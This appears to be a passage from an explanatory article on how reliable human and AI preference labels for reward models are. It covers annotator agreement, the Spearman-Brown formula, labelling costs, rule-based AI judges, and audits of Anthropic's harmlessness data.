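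Each of these deaths ended up with one agreed code, but the share of deaths attributed to each cause hardly changed. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel in these totals. The German offices also disagreed about many individual deaths while reporting similar numbers of circulatory deaths (153 and 158). A reward model learns from individual pairs, so stable totals are less reassuring for harmlessness data. The Indian figures also don't show whether the agreed codes were more accurate than the originals. Wallnöfer and colleagues warn that an arbitrator isn't a perfect standard and may add their own bias.

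Adjudication, which adds a third label only when the first two conflict, is cheaper than collecting three labels for every pair. Suppose each annotator mislabels a random 24.5% of pairs, which gives 63% agreement. The first two labels then conflict on 37% of pairs, so a developer pays for an average of 2.37 labels per pair. If the third annotator judges independently, the final label is right 85% of the time, the same as with a majority vote of three.

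### What more annotators buy

Because kappa is the share of a label's variance that comes from real differences between responses, averaging m independent labels keeps that part the same and shrinks the rest to (1 - kappa)/m. The reliability of the average is therefore

kappa/(kappa + (1 - kappa)/m) = m × kappa/(1 + (m - 1) × kappa).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. The table applies it to labels with a kappa of 0.26.

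| Labels per pair | Reliability of their average | Gain per extra label since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | – |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Six labels per comparison are enough to reach Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667, and twelve are enough to reach 0.80. These counts depend on the starting kappa, which is uncertain. Anthropic's sample of 320 comparisons is compatible with a kappa from about 0.16 to 0.36, so a reliability of 0.80 could require between 8 and 21 labels.

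The formula assumes that all the annotators come from one population, but the 0.26 comes from comparing researchers with crowdworkers. If the two groups applied different standards, averaging the votes of twelve workers per pair would measure the workers' standard precisely, but the result would still disagree with the researchers. The formula also describes the average of the votes, so a developer who reduces three votes to a majority label loses a little reliability. If all the disagreement came from random slips, the kappa between two such majority labels would be 0.49 rather than 0.51.

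*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports similar numbers for general preferences. Participants rated pairs of chatbot responses to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Half read the responses and half listened to them. A single rating had a reliability (intraclass correlation) of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging about nine ratings raised reliability to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. By the Spearman-Brown formula, text would need 13 ratings to reach 0.80.

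These figures apply only loosely to judgments of harm. Broukhim and colleagues excluded refusals and offensive or distressing content. They also measured the reliability of scores for single responses, whereas a preference depends on the difference between two scores.

Participants in the experiment earned $12 an hour and spent an average of 79 seconds on each pair of texts, which comes to about 26 cents per pair. At that rate, labelling Anthropic's 44,000 harmlessness pairs once would cost about $12,000 in wages, and labelling them twelve times would cost about $139,000. Recruitment, training and fees would cost extra.

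Broukhim and colleagues suggest using AI ratings to decide where extra annotators are needed. When GPT-4o gave two responses very different scores, one person's rating matched the whole panel's choice on 76 to 78% of prompts. When the scores were close, it matched on only about half. They propose collecting two human ratings when the AI scores are far apart and three otherwise, which would cut the cost of the wide-gap prompts by a third. This saving is risky for harm ratings, because a response with a well-hidden danger could get a confident score from the AI and therefore be read by fewer people.

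### Several labels per pair or more pairs?

A developer with a fixed budget can label a few pairs many times or many pairs once. Suppose the goal is to find out which of two reward models is more accurate on a test set. As before, wrong labels shrink the measured gap by a factor of 1 - 2e, where e is the share that are wrong, and sampling error falls with the square root of the number of pairs. The precision of the comparison is then roughly proportional to

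(1 - 2e)/√(c + m),

where m is the number of labels per pair and c is the cost of producing a pair, measured in labels. The table assumes that annotators slip at random on 24.5% of pairs and that a majority vote decides each label. It sets precision with one label per pair to 1.

| Labels per pair | Majority label is right | Precision if new pairs are free | Precision if a new pair costs as much as five labels |
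|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 95% | 0.59 | 1.17 |

When new pairs take no worker time to produce, for example because a program samples more replies to existing prompts, it is better to label each pair once, even though a quarter of the labels are wrong. For red-teaming pairs, a worker has to hold a conversation to produce them. If that takes as long as judging five pairs, about five labels per pair is best.

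This calculation covers only random labeling mistakes. Collecting several labels for the same pair also shows how annotators' opinions divide on it and which individual labels are doubtful. Adding new pairs with one label each can't provide that information, however many are added. Checking whether a particular response is dangerous therefore requires several opinions about that response.

### Written rules and AI judges for harm

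Bai and colleagues left "harmful" undefined in Anthropic's first dataset. In its next project, Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic replaced the human harm labels with labels from an AI model that compared two responses using a written principle. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe how such rules have multiplied since in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*. Anthropic has published 133 principles across several papers, and OpenAI has used 21 general safety rules in training.

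Constitutional AI picked its principles at random, which Li, Gao and colleagues compare to a judge who might apply a traffic law to a cybercrime. Their method chooses rules to suit each pair of responses. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. An AI judge scores both responses between 0 and 1 on each rule. The method selects the five rules on which the scores differ most, with a bonus for rules related to the prompt. The response with the higher average on those five wins. To save work, they train a smaller model to predict which five rules to use.

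Li, Gao and colleagues used this method to build a synthetic dataset, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on it. In January 2025 the model had the highest safety score on RewardBench, ahead of more than 160 models, some many times larger. The researchers also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that choosing the rules with the largest differences gives the most information about the true preference.

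Choosing the rules on which two responses differ most makes it easier to name a winner, but the winner may be wrong even when the label looks decisive. If five rules have equal weight, and four about tone and clarity each favour response A by 0.3 while one about weapons favours B by 1.0, A wins by 1.2 to 1.0. Another developer might give the weapons rule more weight, and no method of selecting rules can settle that value judgement. If the judge's scores contain random errors, picking the largest of 100 differences also tends to pick scores with large errors.

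### An audit of Anthropic's labels

AI models can also check existing human labels. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) ran eight highly ranked reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and counted how many preferred the response the worker had chosen.

| Models that agree with the worker | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs | All pairs |
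|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 22.3% | 42.4% | 37.1% |

At most three of eight models agreed with the worker's choice on 25.8% of all pairs and 39% of harmlessness pairs. Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign of serious quality problems, but pairs without a right answer would produce a figure close to the one for harmlessness. If all eight models chose at random, at most three would agree with the worker on 36% of pairs.

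The unanimous verdicts are harder to explain by chance, since eight coin flips all match less than 1% of the time. The models were unanimous on 30% of harmlessness pairs and agreed with the worker on 74% of those. If the models were right every time, the workers were wrong on about a quarter of these pairs, close to the 24.5% error rate at which random mistakes would produce 63% agreement. The same result could arise if the models shared a standard that differed from the workers'.

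Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine 160 of the pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. In the harmlessness sample, they often chose "both are bad", particularly where the reward models were divided. Many low-agreement labels therefore seem to be forced choices between two bad responses. In a smaller group of pairs, where the choices of all eight models and most of the new annotators differed from the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of cases to mislabelling.

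They then cleaned the dataset automatically. An assistant trained on the cleaned version won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so the result may partly reflect a bias in AI judges toward assistants trained on labels that other AI models approved.

### People guiding AI judges

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to guide AI labeling on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after a two-stage process.

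In the first stage, people verified a relatively small set of labels under a strict protocol. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run to test it. They could consult AI models but had to make the decision themselves. Several language models then labelled other pairs, each time with similar human-verified pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new pairs like those it got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. In the second stage, which used no people, reward models from the first stage checked the remaining pairs. If the best of these models strongly agreed with a pair's label, the researchers kept the label without further review.

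One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3% across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that removing either the human labels or the protocol made the results worse. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.7% on RewardBench but only 70.6% on a benchmark of real people's preferences. Because people disagree, there is a limit to how far better curation could raise the second score.

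The second stage is the weaker one for harm labels, because if the original labeller and the reward model both miss a subtle danger, they agree and the wrong label gets through.

### Can agreement rise while validity falls?

In principle, rules and shared judges can raise agreement while lowering the limit on what a model can learn. Suppose each person independently picks the wrong answer on a random 25% of pairs, while every AI judge makes the same mistake on the same 10%. The AI judges agree on every pair and the people on only 62.5%, but a model can reach at most 90% accuracy by learning from the AI labels and 100% from the human ones. With few labels, the AI judges are still the better choice because each of their labels is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a person's. Human labels become better once the model can pool about seven for each kind of pair.

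Using several AI judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. If eight judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces error only as much as averaging the scores of 1.8 independent judges would.

Evidence from medical coding suggests that coders can agree with each other and still miss many true cases. Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, reviewed 27 studies of injury codes. Average kappa was 0.67, which is substantial on Landis and Koch's scale, but the codes identified only 62% of true cases on average, and only 35.5% for self-harm. The averages for kappa and for true cases identified come partly from different studies, so they don't describe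 one group of coders. In the ICD-11 trial, however, one team of coders reached a kappa of 0.88 on main conditions but flagged only 31% of the records in which nurses had found harm caused by health care.

That failure may have come from too few rules. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that one reason for the low figure was that they had not given the coders definitions of the harms. Clear criteria also seem to have helped in the study of attack evaluators described earlier, where a GPT-4o judge with written criteria for harm matched the human annotator best.

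Broukhim and colleagues' experiment shows most clearly how reliability differs from validity. With about nine ratings per response, the average ratings were fairly reliable among both readers and listeners, but the two groups preferred the same response on only 53% of prompts. Many of these responses were close in quality, and agreement rose when both groups had a clear favourite. Even so, adding annotators to either group would mostly have made that group's averages more precise, without showing which group was closer to what users want.

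A developer can test for this problem by keeping a reference set of pairs, each judged without the rules or any AI suggestion by several of the people whose judgement the labels are meant to express. If a new rule raises agreement among annotators and also brings their labels closer to the reference, it has removed confusion. If agreement rises but the labels move further from the reference, the annotators have started answering a different question. Skywork's human-verified labels come close to such a test, but the people who made them worked from guidelines drafted by an AI model, so the two sets of labels could share some mistakes.
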